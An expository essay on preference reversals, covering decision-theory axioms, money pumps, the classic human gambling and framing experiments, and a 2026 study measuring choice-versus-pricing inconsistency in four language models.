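# Preference reversals in language models and what they mean for coherence arguments

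## What a preference is, and when a choice counts as reversed

A preference reversal occurs when an agent systematically changes which of two options it favours because of something that should not affect their ranking. Suppose a small business uses a large language model to sort its sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and lead B has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,400 job. When the owner asks which lead to call first, the model recommends A. When the owner asks in another session what price each lead should sell for, the model puts the higher price on B. Each answer is sensible by itself, but they imply opposite rankings even though nothing about the leads has changed.

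The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in people in 1971, and language models often produce it when given similar gambles. It is relevant to whether a capable AI system will come to behave as though it were pursuing one consistent set of goals. How relevant it is depends on what a preference is, and on whether more ordinary explanations, such as chance, account for the two conflicting answers.

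### Preferences, rankings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's evaluation of one thing compared with another. Many economists instead use revealed preference, which identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. Revealed preference suits language models because experimenters can observe what a model picks but have no agreed way to observe what, if anything, it values. In this sense, a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another, which a model can have without feeling or wanting anything.

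Decision theory usually requires preferences to be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both requirements are disputed. Against completeness, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. Against transitivity, someone comparing three cars might judge one pair by speed, the next by safety and the last by looks, and so prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that some philosophers see nothing wrong with such a cycle, while others hold that transitivity is part of what "better" means.

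Completeness is hard to test in a model because a forced choice, a question that must be answered with one of two options, produces an answer whether or not the model ranks the options. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks the model each question twice, swapping the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how likely the model is to answer with one of the options offered. A model that always names the first option would score perfectly on the second test but contradict itself every time on the first, so a report that a model "satisfies completeness" means little unless we know which test the model passed.

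If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, the options can be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. It doesn't measure pleasure or usefulness. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 describe a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 900 do.

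### Gambles and expected utility

A gamble's worth depends on how far apart its prizes are in value, so ranking the prizes is not enough to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to measure these gaps. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Bangkok's position between the other two is the chance of Cardiff at which you would be indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends you to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

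With numbers of this kind one can compute a gamble's expected utility, the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, u(o₁) is its utility, and so on through the list of outcomes. For the two sales leads, if every dollar adds one unit of utility, lead A scores 0.8 × 300 = 240 and lead B scores 0.2 × 1,400 = 280. If utility is the square root of the money, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before, A scores about 13.9 and B about 7.5. Either way of valuing money is consistent. If an agent prices each lead at the sure sum it finds equally good, then with the first utility function it would call B first and price B higher, at $280 against $240. With the square-root function it would call A first and price A higher, at about $192 against $56. No utility function that rises with money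 would make such an agent call A first but price B higher.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles meet four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. An agent that prefers lead A to lead B must therefore also prefer a coin toss for lead A to a coin toss for lead B, which amounts to preferring a 40% chance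 of $300 to a 10% chance of $1,400.

Under this theorem, an agent that meets the axioms ranks gambles as if it computed expected utilities, though it may do no such computation internally. The theorem also doesn't specify which utility function the agent has, and the economist Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model could satisfy every such axiom while having terrible goals. He also notes that the classical axioms cover every conceivable comparison, whereas an experimenter has only a finite list of answers, on which some axioms, including continuity, rule nothing out. Experimenters therefore use substitute tests. For continuity, *Sparks of Rationality* looks for a single point at which the model switches from a lottery to a sure outcome, and gives a lower score to a model that switches back and forth.

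### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that violating it costs money. Suppose an agent starts with A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

After three trades, each of which it considers an improvement, the agent holds what it began with and is $3 poorer. This is called a money pump. No utility function fits such an agent, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a dean who charges a job candidate $20 for each of three changes of contract. The third change restores the original offer, and the dean has made $60.

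The pump assumes that the agent is always willing to pay some further sum for the next swap, however much it has already paid. The standard version also assumes that the agent considers each offer in isolation. Gustafsson explains that an agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can see where the trades lead and refuse some of them, but he also constructs other pumps that he thinks work on agents with foresight.

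Coherence arguments extend this reasoning to all capable agents. If no single utility function can represent an agent's preferences, then in some situation the agent will follow a dominated strategy, one that does worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. Capable agents will tend not to throw away things they value, so the more capable an agent becomes, the more closely it should act as if it maximised the expected value of one utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an advanced AI we could not catch making circular choices would, by default, look to us at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser. On this view, the reversals in present models are a defect that greater capability should remove.

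### Why a model's choice is a probability

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain why. Models produce text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a character or a number. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. A setting called temperature controls how closely the picks follow the probabilities.

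A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution. If a model recommends lead A with probability 0.7, the answers from two separate sessions will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An observer who saw one such pair might report a reversal, even though the model's probability of recommending A was the same in both sessions. Testing for a reversal means comparing that probability across conditions.

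There are two ways to get that number. Wasson and colleagues labelled the options "1" and "2" and read the probabilities of the two labels before the sampling step. Researchers can't do this with people, whose choice probabilities they have to estimate from repeated trials. But the method works only where a provider exposes the probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude, and it captures the model's answer before any reasoning. The second way is to ask many times and count the answers, which is necessary when a model reasons first. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a thorough design of this type, which presents every pair of items in four wordings and both orders and samples each combination repeatedly.

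Counting a model's choices gives only a rough estimate of its preference when there are few samples. If a model is split exactly evenly and is sampled ten times, there is about a one in three chance that it will pick one of the options at least seven times. Even when the probability is known exactly, someone must decide how far from even it has to be to count as a preference. Wasson and colleagues used two thresholds, one half and nine tenths. A model that picks lead A 55% of the time has a preference under the first threshold but not under the second.

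### Noise, new information and indifference

Sampling noise cannot cause a reversal when researchers read a model's probabilities directly, because the same prompt then returns the same numbers every time. Wasson and colleagues used this method to ask five models which of two wrongs was morally worse, using seven kinds of wrong and putting every pair in both orders. In one set of scenarios, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven. When the two situations in each question were swapped, it ranked physical harm second from last, even though the order of two descriptions has no bearing on which act is worse.

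Noise is harder to rule out when the two measurements are of different kinds, such as choosing a lead and pricing it. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that an agent with stable preferences can favour the safer option at different rates in the two tasks just because one task is noisier. Under their basic assumptions, stable preferences require only that both rates fall on the same side of 50%. Suppose a model picks lead A in 85% of choices and prices A higher in 60% of valuations. A single ranking with noisier pricing would explain the gap. If the model prices A higher in only 40% of valuations, a single ranking can't explain the results unless the noise pushes answers in one direction, which the basic assumptions exclude.

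The test applies to one agent and one pair of options at a time, because averages can show a reversal that no individual shows. Suppose one person chooses the safer of two gambles 90% of the time and values it higher 55% of the time, while another chooses it 45% of the time and values it higher 5% of the time. Both pass the test, because each person's two rates fall on the same side of 50%. But on average they choose the safer gamble 67.5% of the time and value it higher only 30% of the time, which looks like a reversal. The same thing can happen when a researcher averages one model's answers over many pairs of gambles.

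A model isn't at fault for changing its answer when the question has changed in substance. If the business learns that the $300 customer has signed with a competitor, the model should switch to B. Many cases are less clear. In the moral study, rankings also shifted between more and less severe wrongs, and Wasson and colleagues did not count this against the models, because it may be reasonable to weigh values differently in different situations. Even the sales leads leave some room for argument. A model asked whom to call first might consider which customer is likely to go elsewhere soonest, and a model asked for a selling price might consider what a buyer who likes long shots would pay. Gambles with stated odds and sums and no story leave less room for such interpretations.

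According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome's general rule is that if the context affects how an agent perceives an option, the option's description should include that fact, and if it does not, the ranking should stay the same. Without limits, this rule would excuse any reversal, because an agent could treat "A when listed first" and "A when listed second" as different options and never contradict itself. So calling a choice reversed always requires judging which differences an agent may reasonably care about. That is easy for the order of a list but much harder for the role a model has been told to play. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

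Indifference can produce the largest flips. Suppose a model ranks two options exactly equal and, when forced to pick, always takes the first on the list. Swapping the order changes how often it picks option A from 100% to 0%, yet the model had no strict preference to reverse and loses nothing by taking either option. A small improvement to one option, which Gustafsson calls a sweetening, helps show whether a model is indifferent. If A comes with an extra $5, a model that was indifferent before should now take A wherever it appears on the list. If position still decides the choice, either position is overriding a difference the model would otherwise respond to, or the model has no settled ranking of the pair, which is a failure of completeness.

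The sweetening has to be large enough for the chooser to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between every neighbouring pair and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. An experimenter who added a single grain and saw no effect would learn very little about whether the drinker had a preference.

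## Preference reversals in people

The two sales leads are built like the bets in the earliest experiments on preference reversal. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with about the same expected value, the average payoff over many plays. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest prize, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a larger prize. One P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its partner gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are $3.95 and $3.94.

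In a 1968 study, two psychologists noticed that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the probabilities, while the prices they put on gambles mostly followed the sums at stake. This gave the psychologists reason to expect that choices and prices would conflict, so they looked for bets where people would choose based on the probabilities but set prices based on the sums at stake.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

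In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Of the 173, 127 (73%) reversed at every opportunity, putting a higher price on the $ bet whenever they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

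Indifference doesn't explain these reversals. The students also marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and 65% of them never used the lowest mark, "slight". Their preferences were just as strong on the pairs they later reversed as on the others.

These bets were imaginary. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 students individually, played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out the winnings. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. Before the third answer, the experimenter read back the first two and invited him to reconsider. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet at the offered amount, and otherwise he played it. Under this rule, a student gains nothing by exaggerating. If he thinks a bet is worth 300 points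 but asks for 500, he will turn down an offer of 400 and keep a bet he values at 300.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then set up a table on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972, published in a journal in 1973) reports on 44 patrons who played complete games there with their own money. The players included seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Games lasted one to four hours, and the largest loss was $82.75.

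| Who took part | Chose the P bet, then priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, then priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino patrons, own money, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that bet. In the casino, for example, players chose the P bet 229 times and priced the $ bet higher in 185 of those cases. The gap between the two columns is smallest where students named the most they would pay, because people offer less to buy a bet than they ask to sell it, especially for $ bets.

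The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. These help rule out the explanation that gamblers overprice $ bets because they would rather play than sell. Such gamblers would overprice losing bets too, which would work against the predicted reversal. But in 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the $ bet from a losing pair, they then offered to pay more to be rid of it than to be rid of the P bet.

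### The economists' attempt to remove it

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They listed ways the results might be an artefact. Students gambling with imaginary money might not bother to think. Students who played every bet for real would grow richer or poorer as they went, which might change their appetite for risk. Students might also suspect the earlier experimenters of deceiving them because they were psychologists.

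*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes how Grether and Plott tested whether real incentives affect reversals. They paid one group of students a flat seven dollars. The other group played for real money, but only one decision, drawn at random at the end, counted, so that nobody's wealth changed during the experiment. Choices of the P bet conflicted with the students' prices 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group with real incentives. Grether and Plott also tested whether the word "sell" triggers a haggling instinct. Without mentioning selling, they asked other students for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent between the money and the bet, and found about as many reversals.

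Later sceptics still found reversals. When Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel raised the stakes, the reversal rate fell to 45%, compared with 67% for the same pairs of bets in Grether and Plott's study. Robert Reilly put each student's $4 stake on the desk at the start, because earlier students had told him that the money didn't feel real. He also told some students the expected values of the bets, which made reversals less frequent, though they were still common. According to Braga, the general conclusion from all three studies was that the effect is robust.

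### Why prices and choices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards for everything else. The adjustment tends to be too small because the prize is already in dollars, while a probability is hard to convert into dollars. This has little effect on the price of a P bet, which should be close to its prize anyway, but it makes the price of a $ bet much too high. When choosing, people can compare odds with odds and prize with prize, and have no such starting point.

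One of the 14 students described doing almost exactly this in an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed. He had chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 three times, but he had also priced the second bet higher three times, in the end at 550 points against 400. He explained that he had roughly a one-third chance of winning and that 550 was about a third of 1,600. He had left out the 25-in-36 chance of losing 150 points, which lowers the bet's expected value to 385.

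Psychologists later generalised the idea as scale compatibility, the hypothesis that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so dollar prizes weigh more in pricing than in choosing. If this is right, reversals should be less common when the prizes are not money, and experiments with prizes such as cinema passes found that they were.

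Scale compatibility is a special case of contingent weighting, a model that Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic published in 1988, in which the weight of each feature depends on the task. A toy version shows how this produces a reversal. Score each bet as

score = w × (chance of winning) + (1 − w) × (prize ÷ $16)

and ignore the small losses. For the pair of bets described at the start, the P bet scores 0.99 on chance and 0.25 on prize, and the $ bet scores 0.33 and 1. If choosing puts a weight of w = 0.6 on chance, the P bet wins by 0.69 to 0.60. If pricing lowers w to 0.3, the $ bet wins by 0.80 to 0.47. The person's scores for chance and prize never change, and any fixed w would give the same winner in both tasks.

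The kind of answer people are asked to give can shift the weights, as units can. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives and cost more. About two thirds of people who had to choose took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same table without the more expensive programme's cost and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally good. Nearly all of them named a figure below the true cost, which implies that at the true cost they would prefer the cheaper programme. The researchers' explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and "it saves more lives" is a good one, whereas filling in a number makes them trade lives against money directly.

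Lichtenstein and Slovic found evidence in a set of 49 pairs of bets that people weigh a bet's features differently when choosing than when bidding. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The size of the loss had no comparable effect on their bids. The ratio between the two prizes affected their bids but did not correlate with their choices.

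### Separating intransitivity from bad pricing

None of this rules out that people price and choose accurately but have circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to a certain sum, and that sum to the P bet. If she prices the bets truthfully, she will put the $ bet above the sum and the P bet below it. Regret theory, published independently in 1982 by the decision theorist David Bell and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, allows such cycles.

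In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to distinguish between the explanations. They asked people to choose between the two bets, to price both, and to choose between each bet and a sure amount fixed in advance. The informative cases are those in which the sure amount falls between the two prices, as 475 points would for the student in the interview. He chose the P bet over the $ bet, but his prices imply that he prefers the $ bet to 475 points and 475 points to the P bet. His actual choices between each bet and 475 points would show which explanation fits his case.

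| $ bet or 475 points? | P bet or 475 points? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | 475 points | Choices are circular |
| 475 points | 475 points | Priced the $ bet too high |
| $ bet | P bet | Priced the P bet too low |
| 475 points | P bet | Both prices are wrong |

Overpricing of the $ bet was the main cause of the reversals, and circular choices accounted for perhaps 5–10% of them. So most of these people chose transitively but violated what economists call procedure invariance, the requirement that all legitimate ways of asking for a ranking produce the same ranking.

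The random-offer payment method also met a technical objection, because it rewards honest prices only if people obey the independence axiom. Braga says this went unnoticed for more than a decade. Someone whose preferences are transitive but violate independence could therefore report reversed prices without making an error. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by letting people play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher, so that only the order of the prices mattered. But *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) points out that people then had no reason to get the amounts right, which makes it risky to conclude that they "overpriced" anything. A single preset sum may also miss the range in which a particular person's choices are circular.

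### How much of the effect is noise

People also answer the same question differently on different days. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one man always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted it only some of the time, and more often as the prize rose.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether such unreliability could produce their results. Suppose that people truly prefer the P bet with probability p, that they misreport their preference at rate r when choosing and at rate s when pricing, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Call the four observed proportions a (P bet favoured in both tasks), b (P bet chosen, $ bet priced higher), c ($ bet chosen, P bet priced higher) and d ($ bet favoured in both). The unknown error rates then cancel out, which leaves

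p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ [(a + d) − (b + c)]

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b 0.425, c 0.031 and d 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The right-hand side exceeded this limit in all three of the 1971 experiments. The model still doesn't fit if we allow for sampling error and set p to one half, because b and c would then have to be equal, and b was almost fourteen times as large.

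The test's weak point is its assumption that people err at the same rate whichever bet they prefer. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith argued in 1986 that someone unsure of a bet's value can overprice a $ bet by far more than a P bet. In the example, any price up to $16 is defensible for the $ bet, but the limit for the P bet is $4. Noise that pushes prices in one direction can look like a bias. They predicted that the pattern would flip if people stated their valuations as probabilities, and David Butler and Loomes later found some support for this. But scale compatibility also predicts a flip, since answering in probabilities should give the odds more weight, so a flip alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

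Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values people placed on bets from their choices instead of asking for prices. They had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sure amounts, and took the bet's value to be the amount at which a person would pick each option half the time. When they compared these values with direct choices between the bets, reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. When the same people stated their values outright, the usual strong pattern of reversals returned. Their choices therefore look like the result of a single ranking with some random variation. This randomness can account for many of the apparent cycles that earlier experimenters found, but not for the gap between choosing and pricing, which persisted in the same people.

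### The disease problem

The betting experiments change the task and leave the options alone. A framing effect needs only a change of words. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between these programmes:

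- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

Of the 152 people in this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read the same story with different programmes:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

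Only 22% chose C, although C and D are just A and B reworded. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people switched because the wording changed what they compared the outcomes with. When the options are described in terms of lives saved, people compare them with 600 deaths and see each life saved as a gain, and they tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble. When the options are described in terms of deaths, people compare them with everyone living and see each death as a loss, and they will often gamble to avoid a sure loss.

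Each person saw only one wording, so the experiment did not observe anyone contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike and each person would always answer a given wording the same way, at least half of the people would have picked the sure option in one wording and the gamble in the other.

Critics have asked whether the two versions mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be, with the other 400 still in doubt, which would make A better than C. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported two years later that it remained when they removed the ambiguity by other means. If Mandel's reading is right, people are responding to a difference in content, and their choices are not a preference reversal.

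### Constructed or discovered

Slovic concluded from these results that people often have no existing ranking of the options. They construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes easy to use, so a different question produces a different preference. This is a stronger claim than that people report their preferences badly. A better questionnaire would recover a true ranking that prices had distorted, but there may be no correct questionnaire if people form the preference only when asked.

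Plott, who had failed to eliminate the effect in 1979, proposed a rival view in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives before they act on them. On his account, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task, such as a student's first attempt at pricing lottery tickets, are impulsive and partly random. Their answers become more consistent with experience, and eventually they can also take account of how other people will behave.

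Given the casino results, money alone evidently isn't enough, so Plott's case depends on experience, where the evidence is mixed. Pommerehne and his colleagues had students go through all the tasks twice and saw no significant drop in reversals. But Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that after five rounds of one type of auction, people's bids generally agreed with their choices and the lopsided pattern had gone. In 2009, however, the economists Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found that repeated auctions could remove the usual reversal and create the opposite one. This is a problem for Plott, because a market that helps people find preferences they already had shouldn't lead them into a new inconsistency.

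Some evidence also suggests that constructed preferences are short-lived. In experiments by Simon and his colleagues (2008), people's preferences shifted as they worked towards a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. Simon takes this to mean that people build preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them afterwards. The return also suggests that people have something fairly stable to go back to, which a purely constructive account would have to explain.

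### Taking money from people who reverse

If experience matters, losing money because of a reversal should teach people the most. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this in conversation with 11 of their 14 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only when the experimenter walked them through a money pump, and two refused to change anything.

The student who priced the $ bet at 550 points preferred to play the P bet. Lichtenstein sold him the $ bet at that price, swapped it for the P bet, and bought that back for 401 points, which left her 149 points ahead and him with no bet. He saw at once that he was losing and laughed about it. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent and thought he might change something, but every correction he considered seemed false to him. He thought 399 points was less than the $ bet was worth, and he still wouldn't be happier playing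 it.

Later experimenters used real trades. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien found in 1985 that exploiting people's reversals made them smaller in dollar terms, but not clearly less frequent. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that about three losing rounds nearly eliminated reversals.

The most informative version is *Rationality spillovers* (2003), by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren. Students made choices and valuations in two settings side by side. The experimenters traded against anyone who reversed in the setting with real money, but not in the other, which involved hypothetical choices about the environment. Reversals fell in both. The students mostly became consistent by lowering the price they put on the riskier option rather than by changing their choices, as one would expect if the prices had been the mistake. So exploitation can make people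 more coherent, at least about prices, and some of the effect carries over to settings where nobody exploits them.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed that people will defend choices they never made. They gave 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

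People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had picked the face in front of them, and some cited details that only this face had. One man said he liked the earrings, but the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness. People missed the swaps just as often when the two women looked quite different, which suggests that they didn't miss them because the faces were too similar for anyone to care.

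In a follow-up published in 2014, when people saw the same pairs of faces again after the trick, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected and then unknowingly defended. Explaining the choice seems to have produced the preference. A fluent explanation of a preference is therefore weak evidence that the person held it beforehand.

### What reversals leave of people's goals

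Grether and Plott wrote in 1979 that the effect seemed to suggest that no optimising principle lies behind even the simplest human choices. The betting experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the participants all preferred more money to less. The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed objected that he was losing money before she had finished the first round of trades, which makes little sense unless he wanted to keep it. But he had no fixed rate for exchanging a better chance of winning for a bigger prize.

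A person can pursue a goal quite effectively without such a rate. The two bets the participant was choosing between had expected values of 386 and 385 points, so either choice served him about equally well. Lichtenstein and Slovic, borrowing an argument from Tversky, pointed out that rough methods of pricing save effort and usually lead to results close to the best available. These methods fail badly only when someone sets up choices to exploit them, as an experimenter with a money pump does. Coherence arguments therefore depend on how often capable agents meet someone who does this.

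The findings more seriously undermine the idea that a precise utility function can be inferred from what people say or choose. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that a government that asks citizens what they would pay to protect a wetland or a forest may fund projects that the same citizens would have voted down. People's preferences can be unsettled even on important trade-offs. Everyone who answered the disease problem presumably wanted fewer deaths, but the wording still determined whether most of them would gamble with 600 lives.

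## The same bets and framings put to language models

Researchers can give a language model much the same bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic gave their students, and can repeat each question as often as they like. In a preregistered experiment in 2026, with the design fixed before data collection, four models chose between pairs of bets and also priced the bets. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

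### Choosing and pricing in separate sessions

Twenty-eight pairs each contained a P bet, which had a likelier but smaller prize, and a $ bet, which had a larger but less likely one. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one bet had a modestly higher expected value. Eight more pairs were dominance checks, in which one bet was plainly better, with no trade-off.

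For each pair, the experimenter asked which bet the model preferred, what price it would sell the P bet for, and what price it would sell the $ bet for. The experimenter asked each question ten times, in a new session with no memory of the other questions. The prompts came in three formats, with the probabilities as decimals, with the probabilities as fractions, or with the bets described as things the model already owned. Each model ran at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, which the provider offers to control how much a model thinks before it answers. That makes 36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 4 models × 2 settings × 10 repetitions, or 25,920 calls.

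Because the sessions are separate, no single choice belongs with any single price. The experiment therefore measures how often a choice and a pair of prices, drawn at random, would disagree. Let c be the share of choices that go to the P bet, and v the share of price pairings in which the P bet has the higher price. Prices within 25 cents of each other count as a tie, and half of each tie goes to either side. The inconsistency rate is then

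rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher, as people usually do. The second covers cases where it chooses the $ bet but prices the P bet higher. If a model chooses the P bet 80% of the time but prices it higher in 35% of pairings, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

Some of that disagreement comes only from the random pairing. Pairing 100 choices with 100 price comparisons so that they agree as often as possible shows how much must remain. Of the 80 choices of the P bet, 35 can be paired with comparisons that also favour it, and all 20 choices of the $ bet can be paired with comparisons that favour the $ bet. The other 45 choices of the P bet must be paired with comparisons that favour the $ bet, so the minimum disagreement is 0.45, the difference between c and v.

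In the decimal format, the four models averaged as follows:

| Reasoning setting | Inconsistency rate | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 38.9% | 9.5% | 34.2% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 25.4% | 5.3% | 27.1% |

The first column means little by itself, since a model that chose by tossing a coin would score 50% whatever its prices. The direction and the minimum are more informative. The difference between the two kinds of conflict equals the average of c − v, and the minimum equals the average of |c − v|. Together they imply that about 93% of the unavoidable disagreement ran in the human direction at the lowest setting, and about 87% at the highest. The overall level is also close to the human level in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where the corresponding shares were 42.5% and 3.1%.

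More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. But it mainly made the answers steadier. The part of the disagreement that a better pairing could remove fell from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6, while the part that no pairing could remove fell only from 34.2 to 27.1. Longer answers don't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini's visible answers were slightly shorter at the highest reasoning setting.

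The models made few errors on the dominance checks, so they could compare bets when there was no trade-off. They became inconsistent when one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. We would expect this from scale compatibility, the idea that dollar prizes weigh more when the answer is in dollars.

### Ties, separate sessions and familiar bets

The measure can also count indifference as conflict. Suppose a model prices every bet at its expected value and picks the safer bet whenever two are equal. On an evenly matched pair its prices tie, so v is 0.5, while c is 1. Its inconsistency rate is 50%, all of it in the human direction, though it has never ranked the $ bet above the P bet. A model that always chose the P bet and priced both bets at random would get the same score.

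O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a test that would separate such cases from real reversals, because it requires the two rates to fall on opposite sides of 50%. The worked example, with 80% and 35%, meets that condition, but an average over models and pairs can't show how many individual cases do. The results are good evidence that choosing and pricing shift these models' answers in different directions, and weaker evidence about how often the shift is large enough to reverse a ranking.

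Using separate sessions also makes this experiment different from the human one, in which the same student chose and priced. The network might answer some prompts as a cautious adviser and others as a keen trader, with each session coherent by itself. This is possible even if the comparison is between two stable probabilities from the same trained network and so doesn't depend on memory. Asking both questions in one session would be closer to the human design, but the model could then adjust its second answer to fit the first.

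Another worry is that a model trained to predict text may reproduce preference reversals when given similar bets, because it has read about them. Fifty years of papers and textbooks describe people choosing the P bet and overpricing the $ bet. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested a related possibility by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as gains. The models then accepted or refused a series of coin-toss bets. The degree of loss aversion in the abstract predicted the degree in their answers, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias.

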